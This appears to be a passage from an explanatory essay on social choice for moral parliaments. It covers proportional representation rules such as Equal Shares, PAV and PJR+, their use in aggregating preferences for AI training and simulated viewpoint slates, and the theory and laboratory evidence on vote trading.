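Some evidence suggests that people don't need clusters to feel represented. Gelauff describes a randomized trial by Venkat in which a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from computational social choice, the study of voting rules as algorithms, than by one from Polis, which clusters participants. The summaries may have differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't show that clustering caused the difference.

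### People who belong to more than one cluster

Polis puts each participant in one group, but many people hold parts of several value systems. If the parliament divides a person's seat between her outlooks, as Clatterbuck and colleagues do, she gets no extra weight by claiming five outlooks instead of one. Dividing seats may require a larger parliament. If one member of the cooperative were split equally among three views, it would take 300 seats, three per member, to avoid fractions.

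Dividing a seat can misrepresent its owner, however. Suppose a member is evenly divided between two views whose scales she thinks are comparable. Option X scores 10 on the first view and 1 on the second, while option Y scores 4 on both. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she prefers X, which averages 5.5. But if the parliament gives each view half her seat and uses the weighted Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, her views contribute a larger factor to the product for Y, √(4 × 4) = 4, than for X, √(10 × 1) ≈ 3.2. Her two half-delegates would then favor Y, which she would not choose.

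Whether that is a mistake depends on how she thinks her own uncertainty should affect her choices. Philosophers disagree about this, and most people have never considered it. It seems best to let her decide whether to have one delegate or two. If she chooses one, she has to compare the two views, but she is better placed to do that than anyone designing the parliament.

Someone can also be quite certain of her values and still fit no cluster. Suppose a member agrees with the vegetarians about food and with the pie eaters about how to divide the rent. If the cooperative splits her seat between those two blocs, half her vote goes against her own view on each question. With a seat of her own, she could vote with the vegetarians on dinner and against them on the rent, and offer either bloc a deal covering both questions.

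## Proportional-representation theorems and their use in AI

Even if every member of a parliament has a seat, a minority can end up with nothing, because seats determine only who votes. Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have found voting rules that give every large enough group of like-minded voters a proportionate share of the result. These rules don't require sorting voters into groups first, and one voter can count toward several groups. The member who sides with the vegetarians about food and the pie eaters about rent would strengthen both groups' claims.

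### What justified representation guarantees

Suppose the cooperative's 100 members are choosing five films to show, and each member approves as many as she likes. Sixty members approve the same five thrillers. The other forty approve the same two comedies, and twenty of them also approve a documentary, while the other twenty also approve a western. If the films with the most approvals win, all five will be thrillers, and forty members will get no film they approved.

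If 100 people elect a committee of five, there is one place for every 20 people. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014), Haris Aziz and colleagues argue that a group of 20 deserves a representative if its members can agree on one. With n voters and k places, justified representation (JR) rules out any result in which at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate but none of them approves any winner.

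Stronger conditions cover groups large enough to claim several places. For every group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates, proportional justified representation (PJR) requires at least ℓ winners that someone in the group approves. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires at least one member of the group to approve at least ℓ winners.

| Films shown | JR | PJR | EJR |
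|---|---|---|---|
| Five thrillers | fails | fails | fails |
| Four thrillers and a comedy | holds | fails | fails |
| Three thrillers, the documentary and the western | holds | holds | fails |
| Three thrillers and both comedies | holds | holds | holds |

One comedy is enough for JR, because every member then has something to watch. But the forty members can claim two places and agree on two films, so PJR requires two films that each appeal to at least one of them. The documentary and the western satisfy PJR, although each of the forty likes only one of them and would have liked both comedies. EJR rules out that result.

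PJR and EJR also have an odd flaw, which is that a program can start to fail them because some members come to like it more. Suppose that the forty agree on only one comedy, that thirty of them also approve the documentary, and that the cooperative shows the documentary and four thrillers. This program satisfies PJR, because the forty share only one film and can claim only one place. Now suppose the other ten start to like the documentary too. Nobody is worse off, but the forty now share two films and can claim two places, so the same program fails PJR.

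Markus Brill and Jannik Peters fixed this in 2023 with a condition called PJR+. A group of ℓ × n/k voters no longer has to share ℓ candidates. If its members all approve a single candidate who lost, at least ℓ winners must have a supporter in the group. The forty all approve the losing comedy, so PJR+ rejects the program both before and after the ten change their minds. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, prove that any test of proportionality with four mild properties must be at least as strict as PJR+:

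- If the voters divide into parties, each party gets at least its share of the seats, rounded down.
- Removing losing candidates never makes a fair result unfair.
- A voter who gets everything she approves gives nobody grounds for complaint.
- Extra support for the winners never makes a fair result unfair.

The Method of Equal Shares is one of several practical rules that satisfy these conditions. It gives each member an imaginary budget of 1 and prices each film at 20, so the members can afford five films together. A film's supporters split its price equally, and the rule keeps buying whichever film costs each supporter least. A thriller costs its sixty supporters a third each, so they can afford three. A comedy costs its forty supporters a half each, so they can afford two. Dong and Peters note that the method always satisfies EJR and PJR+.

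Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, reaches the same result by adding up points. A voter's first approved winner is worth 1 point, her second 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on. A second comedy adds 20 points (40 × 1/2), while a fourth thriller would add only 15 (60 × 1/4).

Even the strictest of these conditions allows many different outcomes. Nineteen members who agree about every film may get nothing. EJR guarantees ℓ approved winners to only one member of a group, and the others may get fewer. When voters divide into parties, PJR, EJR and PJR+ guarantee each party no more than its share of the seats, rounded down. Clusters with 53%, 24% and 23% of the people must get at least 5, 2 and 2 of ten seats, but the tenth may go to any of them.

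Core stability is a more demanding test. Under it, forty members could reject a program if they could name two films that would give each of them more approved films than the whole program does. Dong and Peters report that no known rule always passes this test, and that nobody knows whether an outcome that passes always exists.

The conditions also don't account for how much people dislike a winner. If 20 members approve one film and nothing else, the cooperative must show it even if it disgusts the other 80. Those 80 can stay home that night, but people usually can't opt out of a collective decision.

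### Proportional rules for repeated decisions

Voters can also share out a series of decisions. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) address the problem of a 51% bloc that wins every vote. Under the conditions they adapt from committee elections, a group that makes up a fifth of the voters and always agrees is entitled to a fifth of the decisions. If its members agree only half the time, the group is entitled to a tenth.

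Suppose the cooperative plans ten dinners, and each member approves the dishes that Kira's table lists as permissible on that member's view. Linguine gets 50 approvals, pie 40 and curry 30. If the cooperative always picks the dish with the most approvals, the members eat linguine every night. Under Equal Shares, they eat linguine five times, pie four times and curry once.

| Members | Dishes they approve | Dinners they approve if the most popular dish wins | Dinners they approve under Equal Shares |
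|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who care only about human welfare | pie | 0 | 4 |
| 30 who care about vertebrates | linguine | 10 | 5 |
| 10 who care about all animals | curry | 0 | 1 |
| 20 who only reject pork | linguine, curry | 10 | 6 |

A nightly lottery would produce the same average if the last twenty voted for linguine, but ten draws could easily include no curry. Equal Shares involves no randomness here and, unlike Bostrom's proposal, doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief about the voting rule.

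The strength of a rule's guarantee depends on how much the group knows in advance. Chandak and colleagues show that a rule based on Edvard Phragmén's 1894 work satisfies PJR while making each decision as it comes up. Their version of Equal Shares requires the number of decisions in advance, and satisfies EJR only for groups that agree every time. PAV satisfies EJR in full but requires everyone's preferences on every decision at the start. Edith Elkind and colleagues have shown that no rule can satisfy EJR in full while making decisions one at a time, even if the total number is known.

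In related work on "perpetual voting", Martin Lackner (2020) proposed protections for individual voters, including the condition that every voter should approve of at least one decision within any period of a certain length. Piotr Skowron and Adrian Górecki (2022) studied public decisions with only two options, yes or no. Proportionality is easier to achieve there, partly because everyone on the losing side wants the same outcome.

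Chandak and colleagues suggest that such rules could replace bargaining in a moral parliament, because bargaining is hard to specify. That would make the parliament much easier to compute, but it would no longer account for how much each decision matters to each theory. Jenny, for example, is evenly divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality, so each theory is entitled to one of her two decisions. If she lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk, each theory gets the decision that matters more to it and scores +9. If she kills one person and gives the money to homeless people, each theory still gets one decision, but both score −9. Both plans satisfy EJR, because it considers only approvals.

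Chandak and colleagues also tested their rules on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They trained a separate model on each country's answers and had the models vote on new cases. When the countries' preferences differed enough to matter, proportional voting spread satisfaction among them much more evenly than a single model trained on everyone's answers. Each voting model represented its country's average preferences, so minorities within a country had no vote of their own.

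### Equal influence or equal satisfaction

Another approach is to score each result by how satisfied people are with it and pick the one with the highest score. A rule is welfarist if it depends only on each person's total satisfaction. The weighted Nash solution and PAV are both welfarist. In *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019), Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron prove that no welfarist rule meets a condition they call laminar proportionality, which covers elections where some candidates have support from everyone and others from separate parties. Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares, which they called Rule X, both meet it.

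The problem shows up when voters have something in common. Suppose the cooperative is choosing 20 films, and all 100 members approve the same ten classics. Sixty of them also approve thrillers, and forty also approve comedies.

| Rule | Classics | Thrillers | Comedies | Approved films per thriller fan | Approved films per comedy fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Shares | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
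| PAV | 10 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12 |

Under Equal Shares, everyone pays the same amount for the classics and has half her budget left, so the two groups divide the other ten films 6 to 4. PAV instead makes the total number of chosen films that each group likes proportional to the group's size, so a 60 to 40 split of voters gives totals of 18 and 12. The comedy fans already like the ten classics, so they get only two comedies.

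The weighted Nash solution gives eight thrillers and two comedies if the disagreement point is no films at all, and six thrillers and four comedies if it is the ten classics.

Peters and Skowron's proof uses two elections in which the same two sets of totals are possible. The proportional result has one set of totals in the first election and the other set in the second. A welfarist rule depends only on the totals, so it can't choose the proportional result in both elections.

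Equal Shares seems closer than PAV to the original idea of a moral parliament, which gives each value system a share of the influence. The comedy fans should keep their say over the rest even though they agree with everyone else about the classics. PAV still satisfies EJR, and its aim of proportional satisfaction may be reasonable.

Welfarism does better when people divide goods that only one person can have. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) proves that, under some technical conditions, maximizing the product of people's utilities is the only welfarist rule that always gives everyone a proportional share to within a number of goods that depends only on the number of people. That setting has nothing like the shared classics. A parliament's decisions are more like the films, since each one applies to everyone.

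### Training one model on divided preferences

An AI system often applies one fixed rule to many cases without tracking whose preferences prevailed in earlier ones. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that score items by weighting their features, such as a rule that ranks food banks by need and distance. Each person has their own preferred weights, and these are usually combined by averaging.

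Averaging people's weights can leave a minority with no influence on the ranking. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow whose direction determines the ranking. If a 70% group and a 30% group have arrows pointing in exactly opposite directions, the average points the same way as the majority's, and the ranking goes against the minority in every comparison. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, the direction that minimizes the weighted average of the squared angles to everyone's arrows. They prove that, over the long run, it agrees with each group on a share of comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population.

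Suppose the two arrows are 170 degrees apart. The ordinary average lies about 7 degrees from the majority's arrow. The angular mean lies 51 degrees from the majority's arrow, which is 30% of the way to the minority's.

| Rule | Comparisons that match the 70% group's view | Comparisons that match the 30% group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 96% | 10% |
| Angular mean | 72% | 34% |

The proof assumes that items are spread evenly in all directions, though the rule also worked in tests on less even data. The guarantee applies only in the long run. No fixed set of weights can be exactly proportional within every batch of items, although the gap shrinks quickly as batches grow. On three real datasets, people's weights were so similar that every method was proportional. The angular mean did better than the other fixed rules only after Baharav and colleagues selected subsets of people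 who disagreed more, and a rule that adjusted to each batch did better still.

Language models learn from cruder information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a question with two possible answers. If slightly more than half of people prefer answer A, basic RLHF trains the model to give A every time, and a tiny shift in opinion would make it give B every time.

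The same thing happens in Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a model whose answers would not lose a vote to any other model's answers. Developers often penalize moving too far from the original model, which can soften the effect.

Kim and colleagues look for a method with four properties:

- Monotonicity: if an answer moves up in people's rankings, the model never gives it less often.
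- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favors it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favorite's probability only to a limit that depends on the group's size.

Random dictatorship, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of first choices, has all four. But it requires people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't always reveal. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and B is nobody's favorite. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B is now the favorite of half the population.

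In the same example, every pair is tied, and one of the three answers must get a probability of a third or less. That answer could be the favorite of half the people, so no method can guarantee more than two thirds of a proportional share when there are three answers. Kim and colleagues prove that the limit is 2/M for M answers, or a tenth of a proportional share for 20 answers.

Their algorithm starts from each answer's worst result in a pairwise comparison. Anyone whose favorite is A prefers it in every comparison, so if A's worst result is 40%, at most 40% of people can have it as their favorite. The algorithm sets each answer's probability in proportion to this upper limit. With only two answers, the upper limits are the true shares, so if people split 51–49, the algorithm gives the more popular answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. In the three-way tie above, each answer gets a probability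 of one third, which is the best any method can guarantee.

A proportional model can't also always give the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the model from proportionality toward the majority's choice. The next table shows their results at the most proportional setting. The win rate is how often people would prefer the model's choice to a baseline. The proportionality score divides the probability of each group's favorite by the group's share of the population, then takes the lowest result. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that some group's favorite never appears. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common alternative to RLHF.

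| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending 20 movies | RLHF | 0.78 | 0 |
| | Proportional algorithm | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Favorite colors | DPO | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| | Proportional algorithm | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Expertise level of answers | DPO | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| | Proportional algorithm | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Style of answers | DPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| | Proportional algorithm | 0.84 | 0.50 |

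The movie result is encouraging and is based on rankings from 1,297 real people. The tests on language models are weaker evidence because the researchers generated the color preferences at random, and in the last two tests another language model, GPT-4.1, chose between answers on behalf of the groups. Even after proportional training, the least represented color appeared at only 9% of its proper rate.

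A model trained this way also answers by lottery. If opinion is split 51–49 on a moral question, each user hears one side, and almost half hear the side that most people reject. People are represented on average across all conversations, but an individual user cannot tell from the answer that anyone disagrees.

### Representing many views in one answer

A model could instead present several views to every user. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposal called simulation-augmented generation (SAGE). If a user asks whether their country should have mandatory military service, the model simulates people from that country, asks them what they think, and combines their responses into one answer. Kraiczy and colleagues ask how to choose a few simulated people, perhaps ten, who represent everyone else. Whether the simulations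 accurately represent real people is a separate problem.

Their guarantee is a version of PJR+ with ratings instead of approvals. Suppose the model selects ten responses and a group makes up 30% of the population. If everyone in the group would rate an omitted response at least 0.8, then at least three of the selected responses must each be rated at least 0.8 by someone in the group. The selection rule resembles Equal Shares. Each person has a budget of 1, and each response costs a tenth of the total budget. The rule first counts only very high ratings as support, then gradually lowers the threshold, buying a response whenever its supporters can afford it.

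Simulating a whole country for every question would be far too slow, so they reduce the number of simulations twice. They first replace the population with a random sample. If N is the population, k the number of responses, ε the extra share that a group needs to be sure of its claim, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails, a large enough sample has

n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

people. For ten responses, a 5% chance of failure and an ε of four percentage points, this is about 9,000 people for a world population of 8 billion and about 6,200 for a city of 1 million. (Kraiczy and colleagues give the 9,000 figure for an ε of three points, but their formula gives about 16,000 in that case.) With four points of slack, a group needs 14% of the population to be sure of one response in ten.

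Sampling also weakens the guarantee about ratings. If everyone in a group would rate an omitted response at least 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, the guarantee is only that someone in the group rates a selected response at least 0.17. A typical sample may do much better, but a group that got only this minimum would have little reason to feel represented.

The second reduction cuts the number of simulations per question. A small predictor estimates where each simulated person's response would fall on a map of viewpoints. The selection rule uses these estimates to choose ten people, and the system generates responses only for them. If the predictions and simulations were perfect, the rule would choose the same ten people as it would after running every simulation. Errors in either one weaken the guarantee.

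Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on simulations of 310 Americans who had discussed the 2024 campus protests, and of users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For every slate size from three to ten, it satisfied the proportionality condition on more questions than random selection or k-means, a standard clustering method. All the practical methods did worse as the slate grew, probably because smaller groups were then entitled to a place and prediction errors affect small groups more.

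The researchers had no ratings from the Americans whom the simulations imitated, so they measured how well the chosen responses represented the other simulations' responses. If the simulations were inaccurate, the chosen responses could pass every test and still misrepresent those Americans. The results support the selection method, but they don't show that people would recognize their own views in the chosen responses.

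One question asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when they invest. About 80% of the simulated people leaned toward yes. On a slate of four responses, a group must make up 25% of the population to be entitled to one, so the dissenters were not entitled to any. K-means and random selection both included someone who disagreed, and both failed the proportionality test because this left the large group in favor with too few responses. That result follows from the definition of proportionality, but a user who wanted to understand the debate would probably have preferred a slate with a dissenter. The slate size therefore decides whose views appear, and Kraiczy and colleagues leave that choice to whoever uses the method.

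Generative social choice, a line of research by Sara Fish and colleagues, addresses the related problem of choosing from the endlessly many statements a group might support, rather than from a fixed list of candidates. They use a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write new statements for people with similar views. A voting procedure uses both abilities to build a slate of statements that satisfies a proportionality condition. Kraiczy and colleagues point out that writing the statements requires many calls to a language model, which makes the approach too slow for answering a user in real time. It could still suit a public consultation, where nobody needs the slate within seconds.

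Small panels have a further limit when their members must rank options instead of making statements. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a few rankings can represent many, a question that arises when developers want to train a handful of models that together reflect a whole population. Two kinds of proportionality are always possible. One preserves how often each option appears near the top, and the other gives any group that agrees on the top options a proportionate number of rankings.

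A third kind of proportionality is not always possible. Suppose two rankings have to represent the rankings of four people. If all four people prefer X to Y, both new rankings should put X above Y. If two or three do, at least one new ranking should. Halpern and colleagues construct a case with 24 options in which no two rankings can meet these requirements for every pair of options. Some of the preferences form cycles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which no single ranking can fully satisfy. The cycles are linked so that any ranking that respects the unanimous preferences must violate every non-unanimous preference in at least one cycle. The other ranking would then have to satisfy that entire cycle, which is impossible.

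This may seldom matter in practice. Computer searches found no such case with four people and two rankings when there were seven or fewer options. The problem also disappears if people's views fall along a line, with each person liking options less the further they are from a favorite point. But people with conflicting values often disagree about several things at once. A small parliament that votes on pairs of options could then fail to represent some preferences that a proportionate share of the population holds.

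Proportionality is harder to achieve when the panel must consist of real people. Halpern and colleagues give an example with four people and six options in which no two of the four people form a panel that satisfies any of the three kinds of proportionality. A panel that represented everyone would need members with rankings that none of the four hold.

### From a list of views to one action

A list can include contradictory views, but someone who acts has to choose between them. Kraiczy and colleagues leave to future work how a model should combine ten selected responses into a single answer. The model could give all ten equal space and still recommend the action proposed in seven of them.

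Suppose a town is deciding whether to flood its valley for a reservoir, and the 30% who live in the valley are opposed. A proportional list of ten statements about the reservoir would include three that they support, but the town can only flood the valley or leave it as it is. Justified representation is almost no help here because, with one place to fill, n/k is the whole town, so the condition applies only if everybody approves the same option. Even then, it requires only that at least one person approve the winner.

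The town could treat the reservoir as one of ten decisions this year and use a proportional rule for all of them. If the valley's residents agree on everything, they can claim three of the ten. But every approval counts the same, so the three might be the bus timetable, the library's opening hours and a new park bench, while the valley is still flooded. The residents would give up their say on the other nine decisions to keep their homes, but a rule that only counts approvals doesn't let them make that trade.

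## Vote trading in theory and in the laboratory

Vote trading, or logrolling, means giving a vote on one issue in return for a vote on another. It might save the valley. If the town has 100 voters, the 30 residents need 21 more votes to stop the reservoir. If the other 70 are split over the bus timetable, the residents' 30 votes can decide it, so they can offer those votes to people who care more about buses than water.

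Bostrom relied on the same mechanism when he guessed that ten utilitarian delegates could get ninety egoists to fund research on existential risks. Without trading, a small party's strong feelings would count for no more than a large party's mild ones.

A trade also affects people who take no part in it. In an invented example, a parliament has three blocs of equal size and votes on two motions. The table shows what each bloc gains or loses if each motion passes. A motion that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

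| | First bloc | Second bloc | Third bloc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion X passes | +5 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Motion Y passes | −1 | +5 | −2 | +2 |
| Both pass | +4 | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Both pass, if each costs the third bloc 5 | +4 | +4 | −10 | −2 |

Each motion has one supporter and two opponents, so without a trade both fail. If the first two blocs vote for each other's motions, both pass, and each of them gains 4 while the third bloc loses 4. If the blocs' numbers share a common scale, the total rises from 0 to 4.

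If the third bloc loses 5 from each motion instead of 2, the first two blocs have the same reasons to trade, but the total falls to −2. Whether they trade depends on how strongly they feel about the motions, not on how strongly the third bloc feels.

The bargaining models of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rule out any deal that leaves a theory below its disagreement point. If the disagreement point is the result without trades, the Nash solution is to reject both motions, since every other result hurts the third bloc. Because every bloc must consent, this would be true even if each motion cost the third bloc only 0.01. Vote trading under majority rule, by contrast, can pass motions despite a large loss to one bloc.

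### Buchanan and Tullock's defense, and a paradox

*Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) traces the modern debate to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Buchanan and Tullock argued that voters naturally trade votes because they face many decisions and disagree about which matter most. Trading lets people express how strongly they feel, which a simple majority vote doesn't.

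Tullock also thought that vote trading would reach the Condorcet winner, the combination of decisions that a majority prefers to every other combination, whenever one exists. He thought that when none exists, trading would end majority cycles.

R. E. Park's 1967 reply to a defender of this position undermines the first claim. Suppose some combination decides one issue against the majority's wishes. If nobody's view of one issue depends on the others, a majority would prefer the same combination with that issue reversed. So the only possible Condorcet winner is the result that voters would reach without trading.

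In 1973, William Riker and Steven Brams published an example in which vote trading makes everybody worse off. Three voters, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, vote on six motions.

| | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | Motion 5 | Motion 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 |
| Ben | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Cleo | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 |

Every motion has two supporters, so all six pass and each voter gets 2. But Ben wants to defeat motion 2 and Cleo wants to defeat motion 1. Ben gives Cleo his vote on motion 1, Cleo gives Ben hers on motion 2, and both motions fail. Two more trades follow.

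| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben and Cleo trade on motions 1 and 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ana and Ben trade on motions 3 and 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Ana and Cleo trade on motions 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each partner in a trade gains 2, and the person left out loses 6. After three trades all six motions have failed, and everyone has 0 instead of 2. A series of trades can therefore hurt everyone even though each one benefits the people who make it, which Casella and Macé regard as one of the few undisputed conclusions about vote trading.

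Riker and Brams also noticed that a trade can benefit both partners only if each hands over a vote that changes a result. If the majority decides and the ninety egoists all agree, Bostrom's ten utilitarians have nothing to trade, because their votes never change a result. A lottery, real or as-if, gives them something to trade, because delegates who believe in it expect every vote to count.

### When trading stops

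One vote trade can make others worthwhile, so does trading ever end? Casella and Palfrey (2018) answer this question in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, using a model in which votes are like paper ballots, each marked with its issue, that voters can give to one another. A voter may end up with three ballots on one issue and none on another. When trading ends, the majority of ballots decides each issue.

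An allocation of ballots is stable if no group of voters could trade ballots among themselves and get a result they all prefer. If an allocation is unstable, some group makes such a trade, then perhaps another group does, and so on. The voters are short-sighted, judging each trade as if the vote would follow immediately.

If only pairs trade, and they exchange only the ballots needed to change a result, trading always stops. A voter's score is the sum of the values she places on the issues of the ballots she holds, counting each ballot separately. Each trade raises both traders' scores. In Riker and Brams's example, every trader gives up a ballot on a motion she values at 2 and receives one on a motion she values at 4, so her score rises by 2. Because the number of ballots is finite, scores can't rise forever.

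Larger groups can trade in cycles. After the three trades above, Ana, Ben and Cleo could all agree to return their ballots, and each would gain 2. Ben and Cleo would then have the same reason to trade as at the start. But Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. If every worthwhile trade has some chance of happening next, the voters will eventually reach one.

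When groups of any size can trade, every stable result is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Otherwise, all the voters could agree to change it. Buchanan and Tullock were therefore partly right, but Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. Suppose that after their first trade, Ben and Cleo also trade on motions 3 and 6. Casella and Macé point out that the result is stable. Ben and Cleo get 5 each, and Ana gets −8. An allocation in which one voter holds most of the ballots on every issue is stable too.

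Trading doesn't reliably lead to the Condorcet winner either. It does when there are only three voters or only two issues. With more of both, Casella and Palfrey give an example in which five voters start at the Condorcet winner and trade their way to a different stable result.

Casella and Macé report that voters who see further ahead do worse under one definition of foresight, in which voters judge a trade by where the whole chain of trades will end. Such voters may have no path to a stable allocation, and if they trade at all they can't end up at the Condorcet winner. On this evidence, making the delegates in an imagined parliament shrewder wouldn't make their trades good for everyone.

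### Trading votes in the laboratory

In *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2017) tested the theory on 85 students in six sessions. The students sat at computers in committees of five and decided on two or three motions. Everyone could see how many points each member would earn from each result and how many ballots each member held.

A student could post an offer, such as a ballot on motion A for a ballot on motion B. If someone accepted, the computer showed the student who made the offer the results the trade would produce, and she could confirm or cancel. Trading lasted three minutes (two when there were only two motions), plus ten seconds after every trade. The computer then cast every ballot the way its holder preferred.

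These were the points in the version with two motions. Each student earned them only if the motion went the way she preferred.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion A | 49 if it passes | 29 if it fails | 29 if it fails | 12 if it passes | 12 if it fails |
| Motion B | 12 if it passes | 12 if it fails | 49 if it fails | 29 if it passes | 49 if it passes |

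Without trades, A fails and B passes. Students 1 and 3 both lose on the motion that matters more to them, so they should swap ballots, which reverses both results. Student 1 then earns 49 instead of 12, and student 3 earns 49 instead of 29. But now students 2 and 4 lose on the motion that matters more to them. When they swap ballots, A fails again and B passes again. The predicted trading therefore stops after two swaps, with the same result as no trading.

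The committees' final allocation was stable, as the theory predicted, in 76% of rounds with two motions and in 64% of rounds in each of the two versions with three motions. In every version, more than 80% of final allocations were either stable or one trade away from stability. Simulated committees that traded at random ended further from stability than the real ones, although random trading also produces many stable allocations, because it breaks up the narrow majorities that make further trades worthwhile.

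Across the three versions, the theory also predicted that students in particular positions would finish with more than one ballot on a motion in 14 cases and fewer than one in 15. Their average holdings moved in the predicted direction in all 29 cases, but not as far. Students predicted to hold no ballots held 0.56 on average, and those predicted to hold about two held 1.43.

The individual trades fitted the theory less well, and many changed no result. Students collected extra ballots on the motions they cared about most, perhaps to protect themselves against other people's trades. So the assumption that voters think only about the immediate result seems wrong, but Casella and Palfrey found that a model of fully farsighted voters also fitted the trades badly. *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey 2021), the published account of the experiment, also reports that the theory predicted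 well where trading would end but had less support for the steps along the way.

The experiment offers some hope of predicting what a small parliament would decide. But the students knew exactly what everyone else wanted, and the software carried out every trade, so they didn't have to trust each other. Real delegates would usually have neither advantage.

### Markets for votes

Delegates might also offer something other than their own votes in exchange for votes, such as a share of the person's budget or an open-ended favor. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies committees whose members can buy one another's votes with money before a single decision.

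In one example, option M is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, and option E is worth 30 to Eve. The majority would choose M, although E is worth more in total. If Eve paid Maud and Mary 13 each for their votes, all three would be better off.

An open market won't produce that deal. Eve needs only one extra vote, so she has no reason to buy two. Once she has bought Maud's vote, Mary's is worthless, and Mary will sell it for any price. At every price, the number of votes for sale differs from the number people want to buy.

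Casella and colleagues get around this by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, and requiring supply to match demand only on average. In the resulting equilibrium, any trade leaves one of the two people who care most about the decision with a majority of the votes.

Eve's control is good if she cares far more than everyone else put together, but otherwise it can be bad. If E were worth only 15 to Eve, she would be just as likely to end up in control, even though M is worth 22 to Maud and Mary together. When the committee is large enough, the market does worse on average than a plain majority vote.

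In the laboratory, people paid more for votes than the theory predicted, though prices fell as they gained experience. One person ended up with a majority of the votes less often than predicted, but in small markets the rate reached 80% in the later trials. The total value of the decisions was close to what the theory predicted.

An open market for votes can also give a minority too much power. Casella and Macé describe a later model by Casella and Sébastien Turban in which everyone knows which side each voter is on. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, whether it makes up 40% of the voters or 4%. Only the voter with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy control, so the size of each side hardly matters. In a moral parliament that worked this way, the weights assigned to delegates would hardly affect which side won.

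Giving each side a single negotiator seems to help. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) compares an open market for votes with bargaining between the leaders of two groups. In the experiment that Casella and Macé report, two people faced three. When the leaders bargained, the minority won less often than would maximize total value, but all five people together still did better than under majority rule. The open market produced too many minority victories and did worse than majority rule. This favors a parliament in which blocs negotiate through their leaders, although the experiment covers one decision and very small groups.

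The voting rule matters at least as much. Casella and Macé report models by Xefteris and Ziros in which an option's influence rises in proportion to its votes, so no single vote decides the whole result. A lottery weighted by votes has the same property in expectation. If voters' preferences are private and drawn from the same distribution, allowing vote buying leaves nobody worse off on average than forbidding it. If voters know one another's preferences, the result can again be worse than no trading.

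Laboratory tests of these models found gains under the proportional rule and losses under majority rule, though some people lost out in the long run even under the proportional rule. These results indirectly support Bostrom's lottery, but they apply best when nobody knows what the others want, and delegates who can work out one another's theories would know this.

Casella and Macé conclude that neither kind of trading reliably improves on majority rule, and that giving each voter a budget of votes to spread over several decisions, without bargaining, looks more promising.

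### Promises and the order of votes

All of these results assume that trades hold. If the blocs in the invented parliament can only make promises, their deal on motions X and Y may not last. The third bloc could offer to vote for X if the first bloc votes against Y. The first bloc would then get 5 instead of 4, and the third would lose 2 instead of 4. The second bloc, now losing 1, could join the third to defeat both motions, since each of them would do better at 0. All three blocs would then be back at 0, and the first two would have the same reason to trade as before.

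This can't happen when the ballots themselves change hands. After the first trade, the first bloc holds two of the three ballots on X and the second holds two of the three on Y, so neither needs the third bloc's ballots. Binding trades therefore make the parliament's decision predictable, but they also leave the third bloc no way to regain influence over it.

Partners in a vote trade can gain by breaking their promises. If the vote on X comes first, the second bloc must vote against its own interest and hope that the first bloc later does the same on Y. By then the first bloc has X and is better off by 1 if it votes against Y. If the second bloc expects this, it won't vote for X.

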